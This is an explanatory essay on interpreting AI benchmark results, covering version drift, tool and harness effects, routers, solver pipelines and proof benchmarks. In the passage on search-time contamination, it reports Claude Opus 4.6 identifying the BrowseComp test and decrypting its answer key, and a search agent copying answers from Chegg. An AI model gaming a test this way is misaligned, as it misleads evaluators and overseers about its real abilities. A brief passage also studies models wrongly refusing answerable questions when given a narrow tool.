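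The newer models averaged 0.365 and the older ones 0.347 when every review counted equally. When the team pooled all the papers, the newer models scored lower, at 0.412 compared with 0.433. As with the hateful tweets, the newer models had become stricter. They missed more of the relevant papers, 59% compared with 49%, but were more often right about the papers they included.

This is good evidence that replacing the model does little by itself. It is weaker evidence of a limit on what the newer models can do, because six of the eight ran at a low reasoning setting. Huotala and colleagues chose that setting partly to save money and partly because more reasoning had made little difference in their earlier work, but that work tested older models.

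The answer key may also lower scores. In one review, the original researchers had included every paper in the dataset, but the models kept only about a quarter of them. In another, models from several companies agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. These results suggest that the reviewers used information or judgement missing from the written criteria. Some criteria, such as the year of publication, often cannot be checked from an abstract. Rewriting the criteria for seven of the reviews helped only modestly, so vague wording is at most part of the explanation.

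### The Stroop test and the delay before publication

In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which colour words are written. This is harder when the word "red" is in blue ink, because reading is automatic. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading language models failed the test as the list of words grew. They posted the paper in March 2025, and the journal PNAS Nexus published it in June 2026.

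The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to TechRadar's *Un test psychologique classique met ChatGPT en échec*, GPT-4o named 91% of colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57% with ten words, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76% right with 20 words and 24% with 40, whereas people stay at about 95% even in very long tests. SciTechDaily's *Even GPT-5 Failed This Human Attention Test* reports that when a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero.

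The delay in publication matters because headlines such as Allan's (2026) *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* appeared when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were already in use. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only limited improvement. The failure therefore survived one change of generation, but the study has no results for 2026 models.

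Digital Today's *ChatGPT Claude stumble in attention test raising questions for AGI* reports one exception, GPT-5 in Thinking mode, which solved the test almost perfectly by writing and running code. This refutes the claim that a system built on such a model must fail, but not Patel and colleagues' narrower claim about the attention mechanism inside the model, since the code did part of the work.

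A separate experiment casts more doubt on the claim that the weakness belongs to transformers in general. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a text version of the test to many models. Their average accuracy fell from 93% on matching items to 56% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The models lost about 32 points more than people did. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, this extra loss was only about 9 points, and only four of the nine showed it. A researcher who tested mostly small models would have found a large, consistent failure and could easily have attributed it to all transformers. The text version leaves out much of the original task, so it can't show whether the larger models would manage Patel and colleagues' long lists.

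### Which model was it?

Many papers don't give readers enough information to check whether a failure persists. Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers about language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. In 74%, the description of the model was too vague to identify the exact version throughout the paper, and none of the papers discussed the problem. In 47%, some conclusions extended beyond the models the researchers had tested, for example from small open models to larger commercial ones.

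A model's name can be too vague to identify what was tested, even when the developer hasn't updated the model. People often compress open models by storing their parameters with fewer digits (quantization). Evertz and colleagues tried to trick models into revealing a secret key. One distributor's copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed it in 19% of attempts at full precision and in 58% when compressed to four bits per parameter. If a paper reports only "CodeLlama 7B", readers can't tell which result to expect.

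Commercial services can also redirect a model name to a new model. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 under the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", which DeepSeek reassigned to V4-Flash on 24 April 2026. Anyone who ran the same script the next day would have tested V4-Flash instead.

A paper that reports a failure should give the model snapshot, the date of the test, the reasoning setting and, for an open model, the level of compression. Anyone citing the failure as a fact about current models should first rerun the test on them, with a prompt chosen for those models. If that isn't possible, the citation should name the model and the date, as in "GPT-4o failed this in early 2025".

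Rerunning a test is often cheap. Screening Huotala and colleagues' whole sample with Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive model they tried, cost about $66. But once a company withdraws an older snapshot, nobody outside the company can check whether the model failed for the reason the paper gave.

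## What does a score measure when the model can use a calculator, code or search?

Several of the failures described so far went away once a model could run code. GPT-5 solved the Stroop lists almost perfectly by writing a program, and a GPT model solved the shuffled-alphabet puzzles when code did the counting. To interpret these results, we need to know which parts of the task the tool did.

### How a tool call works

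Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, define a tool as an interface to an external computer program. The model itself only produces text, so the harness does the rest:

1. The harness puts a description of each tool in the prompt, including its name, its purpose and the format for a request.
2. The model writes its working. If it decides to use a tool, it writes a request, such as the word "calculator" followed by two 12-digit numbers and a multiplication sign.
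3. The harness pauses the model, runs the program and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, and either makes another request or gives its answer.

Researchers developed the main versions of this idea in the early 2020s. *Toolformer* (2023) showed that a language model could learn for itself when and how to call outside programs. In program-aided language models and a similar method, Program of Thoughts, the model writes a Python program instead of working through the sums, and a Python interpreter runs it. Many commercial models now have code execution built in and choose when to use it.

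A calculator removes most arithmetic errors but not other kinds. The imaginary model from the discussion of GSM8K did 85% of its arithmetic correctly and scored about 73%. If a calculator raises the arithmetic rate to 99% and the planning and formatting rates stay the same, the score becomes 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 85%. If the model uses the calculator on only 80% of the problems, the score is about 82%. The remaining errors come mostly from planning, the answer format and not using the calculator.

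A model that uses code to count objects in a photo still has to decide what to count, and it can get this wrong before any calculation starts. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 images containing a cue that suggests a particular wrong count, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". They asked each question once plainly and once with a hint such as "Ignore numbers written in the image". GPT-6 Astra, the best of six leading models, got 43% right without hints and 65% with them, so it could often count correctly but counted the wrong thing. Giving models a code interpreter raised their accuracy but widened the gap between hinted and unhinted questions by 2.5 to 7.2 points. SAM3, a tool that outlines objects in images, narrowed the gap by 4.5 points. The scores are low partly because the team kept only images on which three leading models had all failed.

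### The model, the tool and the two together

To find out how much of a score comes from the tool, testers can give the same items to a weak model and a strong model, each with and without the tool. They can also run the tool alone, by writing a fixed script that passes every question to it and accepts whatever comes back. These invented scores show why all five results matter:

| Set-up | Test A | Test B |
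|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no tool | 20% | 20% |
| Strong model, no tool | 60% | 60% |
| Weak model with the tool | 85% | 25% |
| Strong model with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Tool alone | 80% | 5% |

With the tool, the strong model's score rises from 60% to 90% on both tests. On Test A, the tool alone scores 80% and the weak model with the tool scores almost as high as the strong one, so a high score with the tool is little evidence about the model's ability. On Test B, the weak model gains almost nothing from the same tool, so the strong model must be using it more skilfully.

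Few testers test a tool without the model, but an experiment in *SpatialCLI* (2026) comes close. It gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that can read images, different sets of tools for answering questions about space. On DA-2K, which tests which of two points in a photo is nearer to the camera, the model scored 91.6 both with all four tools and with only the tool that estimates depth. With any one of the other three tools, it scored between 46.6 and 57.0, about what guessing would give. The depth tool therefore accounts for nearly all of the high score. On another benchmark in the experiment, the model scored 50.4 with the best single tool and 66.5 with all four, so it gained from combining them.

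Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to remove problems that a tool could solve by itself. They asked a language model whether Python would help with each of 3,472 competition mathematics problems, and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems that the model judged Python would help with but not solve alone, including only 13 of 60 from the AIME. This takes less work than running the tool alone on each problem, but it depends on the model's judgement.

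When a model is tested with and without a tool, the comparison is fairer if the prompt for the test without it leaves the tool out altogether. A tester might instead keep the tool's description, so that the wording stays the same, and block any attempt to use it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) argues against this because the block creates an extra obstacle, and removing that obstacle would then look like a benefit of the tool.

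### The Apple puzzles with Python

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (July 2025), Song, Yue and Zhang reran Apple's four puzzles with tools. They tested two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Each model had five attempts at each of six puzzle sizes, from 3 to 13. When the tool was Python, the model wrote a program and an interpreter ran it.

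| Puzzle | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | No model solved nine or more disks | All four models solved every size on every attempt |
| Blocks World | No model solved nine or more blocks | The reasoning models solved every size on every attempt, DeepSeek-V3 solved one in five and Qwen 3 two in five |
| River Crossing | One success, by DeepSeek-R1 with three pairs | DeepSeek-R1 recorded four successes in five at every size, the others none |
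| Checker Jumping | No successes | No successes |

The River Crossing successes are not credible. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make the larger puzzles impossible, yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Either the boat was larger than stated or the marking program accepted invalid solutions, and either error also casts doubt on the successes with three and five pairs.

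The Tower of Hanoi results are more informative, because Song and colleagues also tried a method in which the model writes a program and then works through the steps without an interpreter. No model got beyond seven disks that way. When Python ran the programs, every model solved 13 disks, which takes at least 8,191 moves. The models could write a correct procedure but not carry it out accurately for long. The scratchpad, which let a model save notes and continue its answer over as many as five replies, didn't get any model past seven disks either. With the scratchpad, though, DeepSeek-R1 solved Blocks World problems with 9 and 11 blocks on four attempts out of five, compared with none without tools.

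Success rates with Python also stopped depending on the size of the puzzle. DeepSeek-V3 solved Blocks World once in five attempts whether there were 3 blocks or 13, as we would expect if a program either worked for every size or for none. On the three-block puzzle, the model did worse with Python than without tools, when it solved four out of five.

The strangest result is that all four models failed Checker Jumping every time with three checkers of each colour. That board has only 140 possible arrangements, and a short program that tries every legal move would find the solution almost instantly. The models may have misread the rules, written faulty programs or given the moves in a form that the marking program rejected, and the scores don't show which. Song and colleagues take the failures as a sign that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools, which seems premature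 when such a simple program would be enough.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested only the River Crossing puzzle. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve any non-trivial version and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved versions with two to five pairs, mostly by writing a program that searched through every possible position.

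That method becomes impractical for larger puzzles. The boat and each person can be on either bank, so five pairs give 2^11, or 2,048, combinations, and 20 pairs give 2^41, or about 2.2 trillion. For 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o therefore ran a faulty shortcut and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a wrong plan, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked.

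Khan and colleagues conclude that Python let o4-mini check its own reasoning. Their evidence is a handful of ChatGPT conversations, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Python evidently helped o4-mini, but models don't always need it for this kind of puzzle, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 100-pair version without tools.

### Apple's argument against tools

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so producing one would show little about how a model reasons. They compare a model that asks for tools to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in a maths exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. In their view, tools make AI systems more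 helpful and raise their scores but do not improve their reasoning.

They also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. A model could likewise use tools successfully without understanding the problem. Finally, they argue that we should not expect a model to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps.

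Others argue that what matters is the system people use. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, concedes that a language model alone might lack generalised reasoning in Apple's sense but thinks that one with a simple code interpreter "definitely" has it. He asks why anyone should judge the model by itself when even ordinary chatbots have code execution and internet access. Khan and colleagues add that banning code turns the model into a "human simulator" that must write out thousands of moves.

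The student comparison is a good reason to ban tools if the tester wants to measure how well a model works by hand. It is a weaker defence of Apple's broader conclusion about reasoning, because a student who makes one mistake in a thousand lines of working may still understand integration. The Chinese room doesn't favour either kind of test, since someone could also list the moves by following rules they don't understand.

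Song and colleagues' results are relevant to the other two arguments. All four models got perfect scores on the Tower of Hanoi with Python, so the test did not separate them, as Apple expected. On Blocks World with the same interpreter, the reasoning models got perfect scores and the ordinary models did poorly, so writing the program did reveal a difference. The practical argument fails for at least one model. Without tools, Qwen 3 solved the five-disk puzzle only once in five attempts and never solved the seven-disk puzzle, but every Tower of Hanoi program it wrote worked. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4o is a better example of what Apple feared, because it ran a flawed plan and did not notice.

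A test without tools measures how accurately a model can do the whole task in its own text, which matters to people who study transformers or use a model without tools. When tools are allowed, the score measures how often a particular combination of model, harness and tools completes the task, which is what a company buying the system needs to know. Khan and colleagues sensibly propose reporting both scores, since neither can replace the other.

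### When an unneeded tool lowers the score

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that models given a tool often fail at some tasks they could do without one, even though they are free to ignore the tool. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. One question in each pair needed a tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" with a weather service. The other was on the same subject, but the tool could not answer it, such as "Which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?"

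Without the tool, six models correctly answered 98.2% of the questions that did not require it. When the tool was available, they answered 63.5% correctly. The team then added a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit which questions the model may answer.

| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool available | How often the model called it | Unneeded tool plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
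| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Bad tool calls explain only part of the loss. Llama called the tool on most questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it on fewer than 8% and still lost three-quarters of its correct answers. It correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they are allowed to answer. The results by subject fit this explanation, since some of the worst scores came where the tool's job was close to the question, such as a tool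 for definite integrals paired with questions about indefinite integrals.

The instruction raised the average to 88%, which is strong evidence that the models still had the knowledge. But it also made some models less likely to use tools they needed. GPT-OSS 20B's use of the tool on questions that required it fell from 94% to 72%.

Paturi and colleagues asked the second question again after the model had correctly called the tool for the first. Of the 1,056 answers that had become wrong when the tool was made available, 410 were now right, but 232 answers that had stayed right were now wrong. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, and each had access to only one tool at a time.

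A low score from a system with tools is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the tester has also run it without them. Someone who tested Flash-Lite only with a weather tool could have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the weather.

### Better answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can also improve a model's answers while the reasoning behind them gets worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested seven models, with and without a Python interpreter, on 1,000 of the 1,679 problems they had kept for their PyMath benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.3% with Python. o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points, while GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse.

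They then compared the working in solutions that had reached the right answer. With Python, the models left out more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8%, up from 45.9%), and a program trained to check mathematical steps gave their working lower marks. One problem asks for the minimum of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

where the four numbers are non-negative and add up to 4. The answer is 2/3. A model with Python tried some special cases, sampled others at random, found nothing below 2/3 and declared that the minimum. That is good evidence for the answer, but it doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

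The average differences are small, and they don't hold for every model. When GPT-5 judged pairs of solutions, it preferred the ones written without Python 52.4% of the time. It preferred the solutions written with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most accuracy. Reasoning was generally weaker in solutions with more tool calls, but this may be partly because harder problems need more calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions and found that the model had substituted computation for reasoning in 54% of them. They chose solutions that their measures had flagged as risky, so this is not an estimate for all solutions.

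If a test requires only a number, a numerical search is a legitimate way to find it. The higher score is real, but it is misleading as a measure of the ability to prove things. With Python, arithmetic errors in the working became less common for most models, while errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image use what the tool gives them. The tool raised Mini-o3's score from 33.7% to 55.0% on one set of difficult images, but it didn't improve DeepEyes's score on any of the five benchmarks. The team then changed the tool so that it always returned a crop from the wrong part of the image.

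On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with a working cropping tool and 83.8% with a sabotaged one, so its answers evidently did not depend on the crops. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones until it reached the limit on tool calls. Even when the researchers forced a final answer at the limit, its accuracy stayed well below normal, as we would expect if it relied on the crops.

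The researchers also sorted individual runs by whether the crops influenced the answer and whether the model stopped at a sensible point. Only 21% of the runs by another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, met both conditions, but those runs accounted for nearly all of its 6.9-point gain on V*. In 71% of its runs, the model was already confident before it used the tool or the crops made almost no difference. The gain was real, but it would be wrong to infer that the model usually looked more closely and reasoned from what it saw. The researchers could run this analysis only on open models and with one kind of tool, so other tools may work differently.

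### Finding published answers with search

Search can give a model facts it lacks, but it can also give it the benchmark's answers. Many benchmark questions and their answers are on the public web, in datasets, forums and revision sites. This differs from contamination of the training data because a model that never saw a question in training can still look up the answer during the test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six sets of medical questions to study what happens when a system finds benchmark material while searching the web. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, which searches repeatedly before answering, because they could inspect every search and page. They distinguished pages that merely belonged to a benchmark, pages that contained the question's text, and pages that contained both the question and its answer. In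 one case the system found the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its line of reasoning and copied the answer.

The problem was worst on MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many websites have copied. The system opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical exam.

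It is harder to say how much this raises scores. The team estimates up to 4 points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi Deep Research got 24.8% right overall, but only 20.8% on the questions where its searches returned no benchmark-related pages. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which may not be true. On MedQA, the score was higher on the unaffected questions (92.8%) than overall (91.3%).

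On the 149 questions, search raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 37. The team's detector found a page with the answer for only three questions, so copied answers can explain at most three of the 14 extra successes, unless it missed some. In a check against human judgements on a different dataset, it missed about one leak in six. Most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore probably came from useful information, whereas a high score on MedMCQA deserves more suspicion.

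A model can also deliberately look for the answer key. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that during BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Blocking a list of websites would not reliably prevent this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend running the test in a closed environment without access to benchmark pages, publishing the searches and pages so that others can check them, and using private or newly written questions. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for faults.

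## What does a score measure when problems are passed to specialist solvers?

A model that calls a calculator still works out most of the problem itself. In some systems, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, and a specialist solver, a program built for one kind of problem, does the rest. A planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, a logic solver works out what follows from a set of statements, and a proof checker tests whether each step of a proof is valid. A high score from such a system may be weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

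### From a sentence to a plan

*LLM+P* (2023) is an early system of this kind. A language model converts a problem description into PDDL, a formal language that planning researchers use. A conventional planner then searches for a solution, and the system translates the plan back into words.

Take a small Blocks World problem: "The red block is on the blue block. The green block is beside them on the table. Put the blue block on the green one." A robot arm can hold one block at a time. The model might write:

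```
(:objects red blue green)
(:init (on red blue) (on-table blue) (on-table green)
       (clear red) (clear green) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on blue green))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. A second file, which a person can write once for all such problems, lists the possible actions and what each one requires. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the block is clear and the arm is empty. The planner then searches for a sequence that reaches the goal:

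1. Lift red off blue.
2. Put red on the table.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Put blue on green.

In LLM+P, the language model read the English problem and a separate planner searched for a plan. LLM+P found the best possible plan for most of the robot-planning problems it was tested on, while language models alone failed to produce even a workable plan for most.

Translation errors can be hard to notice. If the model swaps red and blue in the starting position, the planner returns a two-step plan that correctly solves a different problem from the one given. If the model instead leaves out `(clear red)`, the planner reports that no plan exists, so a tester can see that something went wrong.

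*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same arrangement for logic puzzles. Its solver follows fixed rules, so its reasoning is faithful to the puzzle whenever the model translates the puzzle correctly. The system's score therefore mainly measures how often the model translates correctly, though it also includes some multiple-choice questions answered correctly by luck.

### The model proposes and a program checks

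*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, proposes a different division of labour. The model generates a plan, which is checked by external verifiers that never accept an invalid one. If the plan starts with picking up the blue block, a verifier can report that the red block is on top of it, and the model tries again.

When a verifier checks a model's suggestions, the relevant score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k suggestions is right. If each suggestion has an independent 30% chance of being right, five suggestions will include a right one about 83% of the time, and the verifier will identify it. Otherwise, the system can report that it found no plan. The gain is smaller if the suggestions repeat the same mistake, though feedback from the verifier may help the model avoid that. MAKER had no such verifier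 for the Tower of Hanoi and relied on agreement between replies.

A success under this arrangement is better evidence about the model than a success with LLM+P, because the model produced the plan. A verifier alone would score zero because it would have no plans to check, whereas a planner given a correct description of the problem can solve it without the model.

Kambhampati and colleagues also claimed that language models, as a kind of system, cannot plan by themselves. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) reported in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that a better prompting method beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without any outside program. This result and GPT-5's results on competition tasks make the claim look wrong. The case for verifiers doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a model that plans well most of the time still makes mistakes that a verifier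 can catch.

### The arithmetic of a routed score

Many systems use a solver for some requests only. A router is the component that decides which model or solver handles each one. Suppose a router sends 60% of a benchmark's items to a solver that gets 95% of them right, and leaves 40% with a model that gets 50% right:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 77%

If the model, working alone, gets 30% of the routed items right, its own score on the whole benchmark is:

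0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.20 = 38%

These numbers bear on different claims about what AI cannot do:

| Number | What it measures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | The whole system | System claim: refutes "no such system can do these tasks" |
| 38% | The model alone, in one set-up | Snapshot claim: records what this version did |
| 30% | The model alone on the solver's items | Model claim and kind claim: refutes "cannot" if guessing would score much less |
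| 95% | Translation and solver together | System claim, for the routed items only |

The system's score can also hide progress in the model. If a new version of the model could solve 90% of the routed items by itself, its own score would rise from 38% to 74%, but the system would still score 77% because the solver would still handle those items.

Routing and translation errors both lower the total:

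| What goes wrong | System score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| The router leaves a quarter of the solver's items with the model | 67% |
| The router sends a quarter of the model's items to the solver, which fails them all | 72% |
| Both routing errors | 62% |
| Bad translations cut the solver's success rate from 95% to 70% | 62% |

The last two systems have the same score but need different repairs. To tell them apart, a tester has to record which component handled each item, then give the solver correct translations written by hand. If the solver's success rate returns to 95%, the model's translations caused the failures.

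### Routers inside products

A router can also choose between language models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5, as launched in August 2025, as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented GPT-5 as a replacement for a confusing list of models.

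A tester who entered a benchmark's questions into ChatGPT at that time could therefore get answers from several models, and from a different mix a week later, because OpenAI was continuously retraining the router, partly on how often users switched models. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered the remaining questions.

On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the reasoning model got 55% right without web access and its mini version got 22%. If a tester hit the usage limit three-quarters of the way through and the mini version answered the rest, the expected score would be about 47%, which measures neither model. The router also failed at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and OpenAI restored access to earlier models for paying users. Some wrong answers from that week may have come from the routing rather than the reasoning model's limitations.

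Testers can avoid these problems by using the developer interface, where OpenAI offered the reasoning models directly, and by specifying a model snapshot. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned to merge the models into one, so testers should check how the product works now.

Testing through an app makes sense when the aim is to measure what ordinary users get. Omni Calculator (2026), which makes online calculators, deliberately did this with 500 practical calculation problems. ChatGPT 5.3 got 48.4% right and Grok 4.20 got 70.4%. Grok's answer changed 33.1% of the time when a question was repeated. In a product with a router, some of that instability could come from switching between models, so such figures are weak evidence of what any one model can do.

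### First Proof

In June 2026, the mathematicians who run the First Proof project compared a model used alone with harnesses built by university groups. This was their second test, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). It used ten research problems that other mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran all the systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.

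Thirty specialists judged the results without knowing which system had written which proof. Two or three of them read each proof and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An editorial board then gave the final verdict. The first two ratings counted as passes.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | $3,186 |
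| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness passed the same problems as the model alone and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the model alone failed. Its solution to one of these, on random processes, impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human proof. ProofCouncil missed Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers returned errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed otherwise, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven".

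Solving two more problems out of ten is weak evidence of how much a harness helps in general. ProofCouncil's budget would have paid for about 27 runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the whole set, and some of those might have solved the two problems. Someone would then have had to recognise the good proofs, which isn't easy. On the random-process problem, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that relied on a misquoted theorem, an error the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find.

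The comparison was less fair to Momus. Before the test, the problem contributors had tried several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none had solved any of the ten problems. They couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it wasn't available on terms that prevented the company from keeping the data. Momus therefore faced problems that its main model, Gemini, had already failed. Its team also reported technical faults during the run, so its single pass is poor evidence about harnesses or about Gemini.

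Human effort did not predict which problems the systems would fail. Problem 6 had taken its contributors four to five months, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 had taken its contributor about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it, and ChatGPT's attempted proof cited a theorem that doesn't exist.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third test, which had ten new problems and gave negative marks for wrong proofs. GPT-6 Astra alone passed seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, passed nine for $1,888. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra as a base model of another harness, MerLean, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that MerLean passed only four. Evidently, a harness can do worse than its model does alone. However, systems that withheld doubtful proofs avoided negative marks,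 so a low number of passes may partly reflect caution. *From Solvers to Research* also warns that the runs don't isolate the effect of any one harness, because their models and tools differed too.

A later study of the June problems, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), reported four passes for a plain model and ten for a system called Ansatz. Those ten are not comparable with the six passes that human referees awarded. Nine depended on a language model's judgement that the proof was complete, the tenth was a partial result, and First Proof had already published the human solutions in June.

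### How ARC Prize records harnesses

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of general problem-solving, has had to decide how to list systems that pass problems to specialist solvers. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a score of 13% does not mean that the model solved 13% of the games.

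In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

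OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large gap between harnesses when it tested the next model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. Neither harness included a solver, so the higher score is strong evidence of what the model can do when it can remember its own work.

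ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of run separately, with labels. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, while the other lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also leaves code execution and web search off by default and declares any tools it allows. The labels matter because people compare scores across harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's best score, 99.9%, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

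ARC Prize lists harnesses built by outsiders separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. For ARC-AGI-3, submitters report their own scores on the public games. Several 2026 entries resemble LLM+P, except that nobody gives the model the rules. In baseline1, a model writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it and uses it to plan its moves. It scored 99.0% for $400. DreamTeam, which also builds a working copy of each game, scored 38.1% for $18,000. The list doesn't pair entries with runs of the same model without the harness, so the scores don't measure how much each harness added.

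ARC Prize's own entries show how much a harness can affect a score. One, described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scored 95.3%, though people presumably deserve much of the credit. Another gave a model memory and code execution through a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw and scored 5.2%. In July 2026, baseline1 scored 99.0% on these games. Two months earlier, someone who had seen only the OpenClaw entry could have concluded that models with tools cannot play them.

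## What evidence can support a claim that a model cannot do something?

A low score does not rule out that the model would have succeeded with another prompt, harness or round of training. A mathematical proof can rule this out for every model of a given design, whatever data it was trained on. Researchers have proved several limits on transformers, most of which concern what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

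### What researchers have proved about transformers

A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process but adds no layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same. Computer scientists model this as a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Because the gates can count, the class is larger than the word "shallow" suggests, and it includes adding and multiplying long numbers.

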